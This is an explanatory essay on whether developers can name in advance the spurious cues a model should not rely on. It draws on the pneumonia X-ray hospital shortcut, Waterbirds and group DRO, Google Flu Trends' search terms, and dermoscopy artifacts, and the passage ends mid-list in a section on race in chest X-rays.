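# Can people tell in advance which cues a model should not rely on?

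## What it means to name an unwanted cue in advance

Machine-learning models learn to predict an answer from examples, using whatever in the examples helps, including cues their developers would rather they ignored. Developers therefore often list, before anyone uses a model, the cues it should not rely on, such as a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion, the length of a chatbot's answer, or a patient's race. They then remove those cues from the data or train the model to disregard them. This helps only if the remedy works and the list includes the cues that later cause trouble. There is plenty of research on remedies, but it is harder to test whether the lists are any good.

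One example of the problem is a neural network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The training images came from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

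Sorting the mixed images by hospital, without looking at a single lung, already gave 0.861. A second network, trained only to say which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the first two. One giveaway was a metal token that technicians lay on the patient to mark left and right. The pneumonia network could gain a good part of its score by recognising the hospital. Within Mount Sinai alone its AUC was 0.805, and within NIH 0.733, so the Indiana figure was less a collapse than a return to what the network could do once the hospital stopped helping. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, which leaves its figure rather uncertain.)

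A *cue* is any feature of the input that a model can use to make its prediction, such as the token, the shape of a lung, a word, or a column in a table. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere; many papers call it a spurious correlation. A *named cue* is one that people listed as unwanted before the model was put into use or given new data, and an *unlisted cue* is one that the model uses but nobody listed. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. A *concept shift* is a distribution shift in which the relation between a feature and the answer changes. For example, if one hospital keeps its portable scanner for the sickest patients and the next hospital scans everybody with one, use of a portable scanner predicts severe illness only at the first. *Debiasing* is any change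 to data, training or model that aims to reduce reliance on a shortcut. *Ordinary training* only minimises the average error on the training data; papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

Ordinary testing does not catch shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules also work on test pictures from the same source, so a perfect score cannot show which one the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about fake-news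 detectors. The usual split of one dataset, 80% for training and 20% for testing, puts the shortcut equally into both parts. This is why it helps to use an *external test set*, which is collected separately from the training data, for example at another hospital.

### What "spurious" can mean

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect a causal link. Machine-learning researchers seldom mean exactly that. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers, read 65 of them closely, and found four other reasons researchers call a cue spurious. The cue may be irrelevant to the task, hold in one setting but not another, be something a person doing the same job would never use, or harm somebody when a model relies on it. The metal token is spurious in all four senses. It has nothing to do with lungs, other hospitals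 place it differently, no radiologist diagnoses from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient.

Many cues meet one criterion but fail another. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes appear on many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung". As Zech and colleagues note, a model that detects such a by-product of treatment may do well at many hospitals, since the practice is common everywhere. The tube is still an unwanted cue, despite being stable, because the model will miss untreated patients in the emergency room, the ones it most needs to find. In the detection of abusive posts, mentions of minority groups are reliably correlated with abuse, but a model that uses them will flag harmless posts containing the word "gay" or "lesbian". A résumé screener that copies human recruiters may be very human-like in its prejudices.

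Whether a cue is relevant depends on the task. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, where the water behind a duck is the unwanted cue. If the task were to sort by habitat, the water would be relevant and the duck spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks appearing near water, from those created by how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Someone who knows birds could name the water without opening the dataset, but would probably miss the signature without looking through the photographs.

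Of the four complaints, instability is the most direct prediction about accuracy on new data. A developer who bars race from a model because using it would be unjust has not predicted anything about accuracy at another hospital, so a later failure with some other source does not prove the developer wrong. People who list unwanted cues rarely state which complaint they are making, which makes their lists hard to score. A claim of instability should also state the range of distributions it covers because, as Bell and Wang point out, no correlation would hold under every possible distribution.

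### Acting on a list

The simplest remedy is to delete or mask the cue before training, for example by dropping a column from a table, painting over a ruler in an image or removing a word from text. This works only if the rest of the input does not carry the same information. In the pneumonia study, masking the token would not have hidden the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Deletion can also lower accuracy where the cue carried real information, and removing one cue can make a model rely more on another.

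A developer can instead leave the cue in place and change how much each training example counts. This requires *group labels*, which are annotations of which named cues are present in each example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset for this called Waterbirds, in which two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can get nearly all of those wrong and still have high average accuracy. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of answer and cue where the model does worst, reveals this failure. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

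One fix is to weight each group by the inverse of its size. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes further and minimises the largest group risk:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

θ is the model's adjustable parameters, g is a group, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on input x with correct answer y. The expectation is the average loss over the training examples in group g. The formula therefore picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on their worst group. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each step, it raises the weights of groups with high loss so that their examples count more in the next step.

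Group DRO did little on its own, because a large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves almost nothing to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to penalise large parameters or stop training early before the method helped. With each approach tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for weighting by group size and 91.4% for group DRO. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the named cue was a negation word, the figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7% in the same order, so weighting by group size did slightly worse than ordinary training.

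The objective covers any test data that remixes the listed groups. It does not protect against a cue that defines no group, and Sagawa and colleagues leave shifts beyond "pre-specified" groups to future work. Naming a cue that is only related to the real one can still help. When they trained models to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, the real shortcut was gender. They replaced the gender label with a related one, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four distractors. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training.

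A third approach changes the model's internal features, the numbers that a neural network computes from each input and uses to make its prediction. The developer adds a penalty during training to keep these features from revealing the cue. One version trains a second, small network to guess the cue from the features, and penalises the main network whenever the guess is right. Another, called CORAL, penalises differences between groups in the averages and spreads of the features, as Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Spawrious*. On their benchmark of AI-generated dog pictures, CORAL averaged 70.75% with a small network, against 63.53% for group DRO and 63.09% for ordinary training. The approach has a weakness when the cue and the correct answer usually occur together. If 95% of waterbirds appear on water, features that reveal the bird also reveal the background 95% of the time,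 so a penalty that hides the background completely must also hide some information about the bird.

The last remedy is to vary the cue at random in the training data. For example, a developer can cut out each bird and paste it onto a background chosen by coin toss. The background stays visible but no longer predicts the kind of bird, so training does not reward the model for using it. This requires changing the cue without altering the rest of the image, which is easy for a background but hard for a patient's age in an X-ray.

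When examples can't be edited, choosing which ones to train on can have a similar effect. Zech and colleagues drew smaller training sets from their two hospitals. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the model's AUC was 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Giving both hospitals the same pneumonia rate lowered the first figure to 0.739 and raised the second to 0.732.

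None of these methods can start without a name for the cue.

### Questions to put to a case

People may name an unwanted cue because of a hunch, knowledge of the field, a statistical check of the data or an earlier failure. When they name it matters as much as why, because a cue identified after the model has failed is a diagnosis rather than a prediction. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different makers, and one of the scanners stored its images with the colours inverted. A network could tell the two departments apart without error. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they later looked through the images by hand.

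If a cue predicts the answer in the data, the model could have used it, but may not have. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, screens for actual use with examples where the cue is present but the correct answer is not the one it usually goes with. Suppose the word "never" usually goes with the label "contradiction". The test takes sentence pairs that contain "never" but do not contradict each other, and counts how often the model predicts "contradiction" anyway. If it does so significantly more often than when "never" is absent, the model probably relies on the word. The paired training sets in the pneumonia study provide similar evidence, because the AUC on new images from the same hospitals rose as the hospital became more predictive.

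Checking whether the remedy reduced the model's use of the cue requires repeating the same test on the repaired model. Higher accuracy is not enough evidence, because retraining changes many things at once, and the hospital may be as easy to identify after the token is masked as it was before.

We can judge a named cue by how much of a model's loss in accuracy it explains when the data changes. In an invented example, a model is right 90% of the time at the hospital where it was developed and 70% at a new site. Its developers remove the cue on their list, retrain the model, and get 74% at the new site. The cue therefore explains 4 of the 20 points lost, or a fifth. The developers were right to list the cue because it did harm, but most of the loss came from something else.

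Suppose the retrained model also drops to 88% at the original hospital. The gap between the sites then narrows by 6 points, from 20 to 14, but 2 of those points come from doing worse at the original hospital and only 4 from recovery at the new site. The 16 points still lost at the new site can't all be attributed to unlisted cues either. The new site may have harder cases, or its doctors may apply the diagnosis more strictly; Zech and colleagues suspected that their own labels were looser for Mount Sinai than for the other two systems. The share of patients with the diagnosis may also differ. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news dataset, separates the part of an accuracy collapse due to a different share of fake and real stories from the part due to a lost ability to tell them apart. Few studies make this separation, so in many cases the answer can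 only be rough.

### Benchmarks built around the named cue

Standard benchmarks cannot settle whether listing unwanted cues in advance works, because their makers build them around a known cue. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The background is both the cue given to the method and the one whose link with the answer changes at test time. Anyone who names the background is therefore right by construction, and the design ensures that the named cue explains nearly all of the loss.

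Newer benchmarks follow the same plan. In one version of the dog benchmark by Lynch and colleagues, most training bulldogs stand in a desert and every test bulldog stands on dirt. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses artificial diagrams of nodes and links in which a decoy shape goes with the answer in training but is independent of it in the test. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) extends the idea to predicting quantities, and again tests on all combinations of the named attribute and the answer. These benchmarks fairly test whether a remedy works once somebody has named the right cue. In a test of foresight, people would have to list the unwanted cues first, and the change in the data would have to come from a source they do not control.

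The benchmarks have trouble even with the narrower job. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results and found that the method with the best score on Waterbirds came second from last on NICO++, another collection of photographs. They proposed three conditions for a valid benchmark: ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods similarly to other benchmarks of similar difficulty. They defined difficulty as how much better a reweighted model accounts for the worst group than an ordinary one does.

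ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three checks; ordinary training left hardly any gap between its groups. MultiNLI, the source of the sentence-pair task above, failed the last check. Waterbirds ranked near the top, tied on agreement with a copy that Bell and colleagues had made using city and country scenes. Waterbirds is therefore among the better benchmarks for ranking remedies, even though it is circular as a test of foresight. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the checks need group labels, so somebody must name the cue before anyone can test whether a benchmark is valid.

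They also tried their measure of difficulty on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, with region as the group label. Earlier work had found that image models do markedly worse on objects from non-Western regions. The measure came out low, so spurious correlation with region does not appear to be the main reason the task is hard, even though region is the obvious name for the failure.

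## Google Flu Trends: search terms removed by hand

From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated how much flu was going around from Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected weekly reports on the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat. But the CDC published them one to two weeks late, and Google could produce an estimate in about a day. After some very bad estimates, the service became a standard cautionary example about big data. The best-known account of the failure is only partly right. It says that the builders removed some obviously irrelevant searches, such as those about high school basketball, but that other cues then made the estimates wrong.

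### From 50 million queries to 45

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They computed each query's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions. They then tested each query as the only predictor of flu, fitting a small model to 96 weeks of CDC data and checking it on another 32. They did this four times in each region and ranked the queries by how well the resulting estimates correlated with the CDC's figures for the weeks left out.

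The builders of Google Flu Trends considered removing irrelevant queries beforehand but decided against it, partly because they might lose useful ones. Rajan Patel, one of the builders, gave a similar reason in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists tackle influenza with data*, saying that if the team had only guessed at likely terms, "we could have had misses". The team also reasoned that if the top queries had nothing to do with flu, this would show the method was not working.

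Adding up the top 45 queries gave the best fit on held-out weeks. The final model had one input:

$$\text{logit}(I(t)) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(Q(t)) + \varepsilon$$

I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that are for flu-like illness, and Q(t) is the share of searches that match any of the 45 queries. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1−p)), α is a single number fitted to all regions together, and ε is the error. The queries are not weighted individually, so a rise in any of them raises the estimate, whatever the reason, and popular queries affect it most. On 42 later weeks the builders had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

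### What happened to the basketball searches

High school basketball is a winter sport, so searches for it rise and fall roughly with the flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) says the developers reported "weeding out" such terms, and calls this method ad hoc. The developers' own 2009 paper describes a more mechanical process. The basketball searches ranked between 46th and 100th, and the developers kept only the top 45 because that number fitted best. They classed none of the top 45 as unrelated to flu. Of the next 55, they classed 19 as unrelated, which made up 28% of the search volume of all 100. Accuracy fell steeply when they added number 81, "oscar nominations".

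The builders saw the unwanted cue in the data before launch, but by their own account the cutoff removed it, rather than a person working from a list. The cutoff kept those particular words out of the model entirely. It did not remove the seasonal pattern, which many other searches also follow, just as masking the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays would not have hidden which hospital they came from.

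The builders had reason to worry about this in 2008. Lazer and colleagues argue that with 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were very likely to match the flu by chance. The CDC also published no regional figures outside the flu season at the time, so the builders had no summer weeks to fit the model to.

### The missed wave of 2009

A new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured how far flu-like illness rose above its normal level between late April and August. Nationally, the increase in Google's estimates was 3% of the increase in the CDC's data. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State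 peaked at 1.4%.

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team of three Google employees and one CDC employee, examined the miss in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. They found that searches for flu complications, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and for the symptoms of those complications had made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made these searches much less than the number of doctor visits would have predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the visits well, but queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2% of the volume.

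Searches for antibiotics and related diseases such as strep throat supplied another 28%. Roughly three quarters of the signal therefore came from illnesses and medicines that people also look up in winters with little flu. This fits Lazer and colleagues' description of the first model as "part flu detector, part winter detector". Anyone checking the 45 queries for silly ones would probably have kept all of these, because they are medical and plausible.

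It isn't proof, though, because nearly every category of query gave estimates that were too low, and Cook and colleagues offer other possible reasons. People may use different words when they are ill in summer. In the first weeks of the pandemic, they went to the doctor more readily with mild symptoms, which raised the CDC's figures without any change in the searches.

The builders released a revised model in September 2009. They used much the same method but added CDC data from the first months of the pandemic and allowed less common queries. The new model had about 160 queries, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of its volume, up from 8%. Its correlation with the CDC's figures during the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original, but the revision had been fitted to that wave, so this did not test foresight. Olson and colleagues found that the revised model closely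 matched the timing of the autumn wave at the national level but estimated only 74% of the actual increase. In New York City it put the autumn wave three weeks too early.

### Two years of overestimates

The revised model later erred in the other direction, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, according to Lazer and colleagues. The worst error came in the week of 13 January 2013. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) gives the model's estimate for that week as 10.56% of doctor visits, against the CDC's 4.52%. Over the period Lazer and colleagues tested, a simple projection from older CDC reports had a mean error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google. Combining the two lowered the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

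That comparison was somewhat unfair to Google because it used the CDC's corrected figures, which are not available until later. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019) uses the CDC's first, incomplete figures instead. Without the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were far off, its mean squared error was still about 2.5 times as large.

### Why the estimates ran high

Copeland and colleagues, engineers at Google, blamed the 2012–13 error on heavy news coverage of the flu season, which they argued led worried but healthy people to search for flu. The builders had named this cue in advance. The 2009 paper warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates, and the service had "spike detectors" to remove sudden jumps in searching. The engineers had known since 2008 that most jumps caused by news last three to seven days, so they built the detectors for short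 spikes. In 2012–13 the extra searching lasted all season, and the detectors didn't remove it. If the engineers' diagnosis is right, they listed the correct cue but defined it too narrowly.

Lazer and colleagues doubted the diagnosis because the overestimates began more than a year before that winter. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was already about 65% too high, an error that was small in percentage points only because there was little flu. They also noted that the 2009 model had withstood two earlier media panics, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the builders had fitted the model to data from 2005–06 and the first months of swine flu. Query selection would therefore have tended to exclude searches that jumped during those panics. Cook and colleagues also left two weeks of spring 2009 out of their scoring because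 of "tremendous media attention". Autumn 2009 is a fairer test because most of it came after the training data ended. The estimates for that autumn were too low.

Lazer and colleagues preferred the explanation that Google had changed its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead people looking up flu to search for flu treatments too. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. The dates of the changes fit the start of the overestimates better than the news does. But the evidence is circumstantial, because nobody outside Google knew which queries the model counted, and no one has published an experiment comparing searches with and without the suggestions.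 Both explanations could be true if the news brought people to the search engine and the suggestions led them to search more.

The winter-related search terms left in the model explain its 2009 error better than its 2012–13 error. A model that detected only winter would give a similar estimate every January, so it would not have suddenly doubled the CDC's figure in 2012–13.

Another cause was that the model was out of date. In 2011 Cook and colleagues described annual updates, but according to Copeland and colleagues the engineers had not retrained the model since 2009, because it seemed to be doing well. In the engineers' own comparison, retraining the same kind of model on data from 2003 to 2012 lowered the estimate for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed about two fifths of the overestimate. Replacing it with an Elastic Net, which gives each query its own weight and shrinks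 the weights that help little, lowered the estimate to 5.82% and removed nearly four fifths. The engineers made this comparison on the season in which the original model had done badly, so it probably overstates the benefit of the new methods. It still suggests that much of the error came from how the model combined and weighted its queries.

### The 2013 revision and the end of the service

The engineers adopted the Elastic Net in 2013. They also used a separate measure of news coverage to reduce the influence of some flu queries when coverage was high. Lazer's group reported in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) that the new estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks and that the peak was about 30% too high. That was a clear improvement, but the group could not tell whether the new model tracked flu better or just gave lower numbers. They also worried that discounting searches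 during heavy coverage would hide a severe outbreak, because severe outbreaks make the news.

Google revised the model once more in 2014, without much improvement, and closed the service in August 2015. It never published estimates with and without the news adjustment alone, so the share of the error due to news is unknown. The basketball searches caused none of the error, since they were never in the model. This doesn't mean it was a mistake to leave them out, since a longer list of queries fitted the CDC's data less well even before launch.

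Some of the problems came from events that the builders could not have predicted in 2008, such as a summer pandemic with few searches for pneumonia, or a search feature launched three years later. But they could have known that their data contained only ordinary flu seasons, and that news-driven searching might last longer than a week. Google also made the search-engine changes itself, so the flu team could have watched for their effects as they happened.

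Tracking the errors would have helped even without an explanation for them, because the overestimates persisted from week to week and the CDC's reports revealed them after a short delay. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* uses the previous few weeks of CDC figures and Google estimates to correct each new estimate. This cuts the squared error for 2012–13 by 80% without a list of bad queries or a theory of why people were searching. Santillana and colleagues (2014) had already proposed a version that chose its queries again every week. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), some of them from Google's flu team, added past flu data to the searches in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*.

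### Choosing search terms since then

Researchers disagree about whether people should pick the search terms. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) uses a pretrained language model to convert search terms into numbers that summarise overall search activity, and its method estimates US flu rates accurately without any filters set by people. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a methods overview from November 2026, lists media coverage as a source of bias and still advises researchers to exclude ambiguous terms.

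Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from pandemics*, directly tested whether selecting search terms improves flu estimates. They took 42 flu-related terms and had a program sort them into three groups by how searches for them rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic. Searches for the nine terms in one group followed flu cases most closely, while searches for those in another were closer to the amount of news coverage. They then used each group to estimate seasonal flu in later years, dividing the data into training and test periods in six different ways. The nine terms alone gave better estimates than all 42 in four of the six tests, equally good estimates in one and worse estimates in one. They explained 90% to 97% of the variation in flu cases, compared with an average of 56% to 81% for random sets of nine terms.

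This supports the idea that news-driven searches harm the estimates, although the terms came from public data, not Google's secret list. It gives less support to the idea that people could have identified those searches in advance. Mesquita and colleagues say that people would not necessarily have anticipated the groups. For example, "flu prevention" was in the useful group, "flu precautions" in the group that followed the news, and "flu safety" in the third.

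## Medical images: rulers, ink marks and patient demographics

Anyone can check whether each of 45 search queries relates to flu, but a medical image is a grid of pixels, and people have to decide which patterns in it to name as cues. They have good reason to try, because medical imaging models often do worse on data from sources not used in training. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review from March 2026, cites a survey of 83 radiology studies in which almost half of the models tested on outside data lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost a great deal.

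Skin cancer images are convenient for studying this question because many of the suspect cues are visible. Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that rests on the skin. Neural networks learn from these photographs to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from harmless lesions. But the photographs also show rulers laid beside the lesion, ink drawn around it, and bubbles in the gel between the skin and the lens.

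### Seven suspected artifacts

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, wanted to know what such networks were using besides the lesion. In earlier work, they and a colleague had covered the lesions with black boxes that hid at least 70% of each image. Networks trained on what remained still reached an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.863 for whole images, so something other than the lesion's appearance was predicting the diagnosis.

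They listed seven features that a model might wrongly rely on: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings, and patches stuck to the skin. They then recorded by hand which of these appeared in 2,594 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive and in 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases.

The artifacts had only modest correlations with the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues offered two explanations: a network might combine many weak cues into a strong one, or it might rely on other cues that are hard for people to find, such as slight differences in equipment or procedure. They thought the second more probable, though both could be true.

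When the researchers trained a separate network to detect each artifact, the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, and they stayed above 0.7 with 90% of the pixels hidden. A network trained on the diagnosis, however, seemed to group together images that contained an oval outline, whether it came from dark corners, a gel bubble, ink or the edge of a large lesion. "Dark corners" may therefore have been the wrong name for what that network had learned.

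In another experiment, they replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, which removes any artifact that doesn't lie on the lesion itself. With ordinary images, a network trained on ISIC scored 0.863 on ISIC and 0.835 on the Atlas, a loss of 0.028. With the backgrounds erased, it scored 0.815 and 0.771, a loss of 0.044. Removing most of the suspected artifacts at once therefore lowered accuracy on both datasets and did not help the network generalize to the Atlas. The artifacts may still have contributed to the original gap, because the surrounding skin may hold real medical information that was also erased, and a model had drawn the outlines of the Atlas lesions imperfectly.

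### Reversing the artifacts in a trap set

Since the artifacts are weak clues in the original data, a network can rely on them without much effect on its test score. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built *trap sets*, dividing the images so that the artifacts were stronger clues to the diagnosis in the training half and suggested the opposite diagnosis in the test half. A network that has learned the artifacts can then score worse than guessing.

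Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, give the figures for a later version. In the undivided data, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was about 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the strongest trap it was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in the test. (The reversal did not work for everything. Gel bubbles kept the same faint positive correlation in both halves.)

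The 2020 study tested a remedy called Learning Not to Learn, which penalises a network's features for revealing a cue. It used seven small added networks, one to detect each artifact. The fair comparison is between versions of the same network, a small one called ResNet18:

| Training | Trap set | Atlas, dermatoscope images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
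| Unlearning the seven artifacts | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Backgrounds erased | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |

Unlearning improved results on every test set, but on the trap set it only raised the network's performance from below chance to about chance. The gain on ordinary photographs was no larger than the variation between runs. Bissoto and colleagues describe that gain as the largest of the three, but they compare a debiased network of one design with an unmodified network of another. Erasing the backgrounds gave the best score on the trap set and the worst on the Atlas, so success against the named artifacts was a poor predictor of success on new images.

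### Rulers, ink and black frames one at a time

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) pointed out in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that unlearning seven artifacts together makes it impossible to tell which ones mattered, or whether the seven added networks interfered with each other. They addressed two artifacts separately, choosing rulers and surgical ink because a group in Heidelberg had already shown that each could mislead a skin-cancer network.

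Their test was unusually direct because it showed the network the same 130 lesions with and without the artifact. To reproduce the bias, they removed harmless lesions with ink from the training data and made many copies of the inked cancers. An ordinary network trained on this data had an AUC of 0.990 on the plain lesions and 0.902 on the same lesions with ink. Learning Not to Learn raised the AUC with ink to 0.957. With rulers, the ordinary network's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.831, and the best of three unlearning methods raised it to 0.958. Unlearning therefore recovered around 60% of the loss from ink and three quarters of the loss from rulers. As with Waterbirds, though, the experimenters had created the bias themselves, so they already knew which cue the network should not rely on.

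Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, tested whether networks trained on unaltered data used its artifacts. In about 4,000 hand-labelled images, black frames (their term for dark corners and similar edges) appeared in 26% of the images of malignant lesions and 5% of those of benign ones. The researchers pasted a frame onto every test image and counted how many predictions changed. The frame changed 67% of predictions in one type of network, 26% in another and 7% in a third, nearly always from benign to malignant. That direction suggests that the networks had learned the link between frames and cancer and were not merely confused by an unusual image. Pasting in rulers changed only about 2% of predictions.

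Pasting frames at random into the training images cut the changes to 2.5% or less in all three networks, at the best setting for each. Dark corners were a good guess for these networks, and a much better one than rulers, the usual example. The experiment does not show whether networks trained this way would do better at another clinic.

### Four outside test sets

Bissoto and colleagues did test that in a 2022 study. They first looked for a stronger remedy. They put each combination of artifacts and diagnosis into its own group, which gave more than 90 non-empty groups, and trained with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. On the strongest trap set, this raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.68.

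They then added a step that changes only the test images, replacing everything outside the lesion with random coloured noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the picture. The two steps together reached 0.74, but the second alone took an ordinarily trained network above 0.72, so it accounted for most of the improvement. The ordinary network had evidently learned to recognise melanoma from the lesion itself, but the artifacts had been interfering.

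The researchers then tested the networks on four collections from other sources, and the results were much less consistent. Group DRO alone helped on PH2, a set of 200 dermatoscope images, regardless of how skewed the training data was. It helped on the Atlas's ordinary photographs only when the skew was strong, and it did not help on the Atlas's dermatoscope images. Adding the masking step consistently improved results on PAD-UFES-20, a set of 531 smartphone photographs, but lowered the scores on the other three collections.

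Bissoto and colleagues then compared the artifacts in the new images with those in the training images. PH2 also has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 also has ink, but the Atlas has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. The gains were therefore clearest where the new images shared artifacts with the training images. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned to avoid the listed artifacts but had not learned to rely on the features a dermatologist would use.

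This is plausible, but there were only four test sets, and the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the results. The gain on PAD-UFES-20 is also weak evidence about the list, because it came with masking, which hides the whole background whether or not anyone has named what is in it.

Masking may have done harm on the outside collections for other reasons. The noise may have disrupted the networks' predictions, though Bissoto and colleagues thought this unlikely because the same noise had done no damage on the ISIC images. They were more worried that the networks had been using other unwanted background cues, which nobody had listed and which also held in the outside collections. Masking would remove these cues along with the artifacts. If so, the unmasked scores were too high. The lesions also differ between collections, and no treatment of the background can correct for that.

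### The camera as a cue

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei meanwhile tried a cue closer to what the 2020 study suspected, the instrument that took the picture. The ISIC images come without a record of the instrument, so they used image dimensions, which the archive's staff had told them were a good stand-in. They trained networks to unlearn the dimensions and tested them on five sets: both kinds of Atlas image, a Korean collection, and two small sets that other researchers had used to compare networks with dermatologists.

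The best of their methods trains the features until a small added network can do no better than assign every instrument the same probability. Across five network designs and five test sets, it raised the AUC in 18 of 25 comparisons. With ResNeXt-101, the design they studied most closely, the average AUC over the five sets rose from 0.760 to 0.805. With ResNet-101, the method lowered the AUC on every set.

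The best reported version of unlearning rulers also raised the ResNeXt-101 average, to 0.791. Nearly all of that gain came from the two small comparison sets, one of which has only 100 photographs and 20 cancers. Unlearning rulers made almost no difference on the other three sets, while unlearning the instrument improved two of them and left the third unchanged.

This gives some support to the earlier guess that the important cues came from the equipment rather than from objects on the skin. The support is limited because image size also indicates which clinic a picture came from, so unlearning it may remove the effect of the camera, the clinic's habits or its mix of patients. Image size resembles the hospital cue in the pneumonia X-rays, where one label stood for many differences that nobody had to identify individually.

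### Race in X-rays

Developers list race, sex and age mainly because they worry that a model will treat some patients worse. Until recently, many radiologists assumed this could hardly happen with race, because they could not see race in an X-ray.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays at one institution and tested them at others. Their AUCs on these tests were between 0.91 and 0.99. Networks also recognised race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

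The researchers then tried to find the cue, working through the explanations that a doctor might propose:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55.
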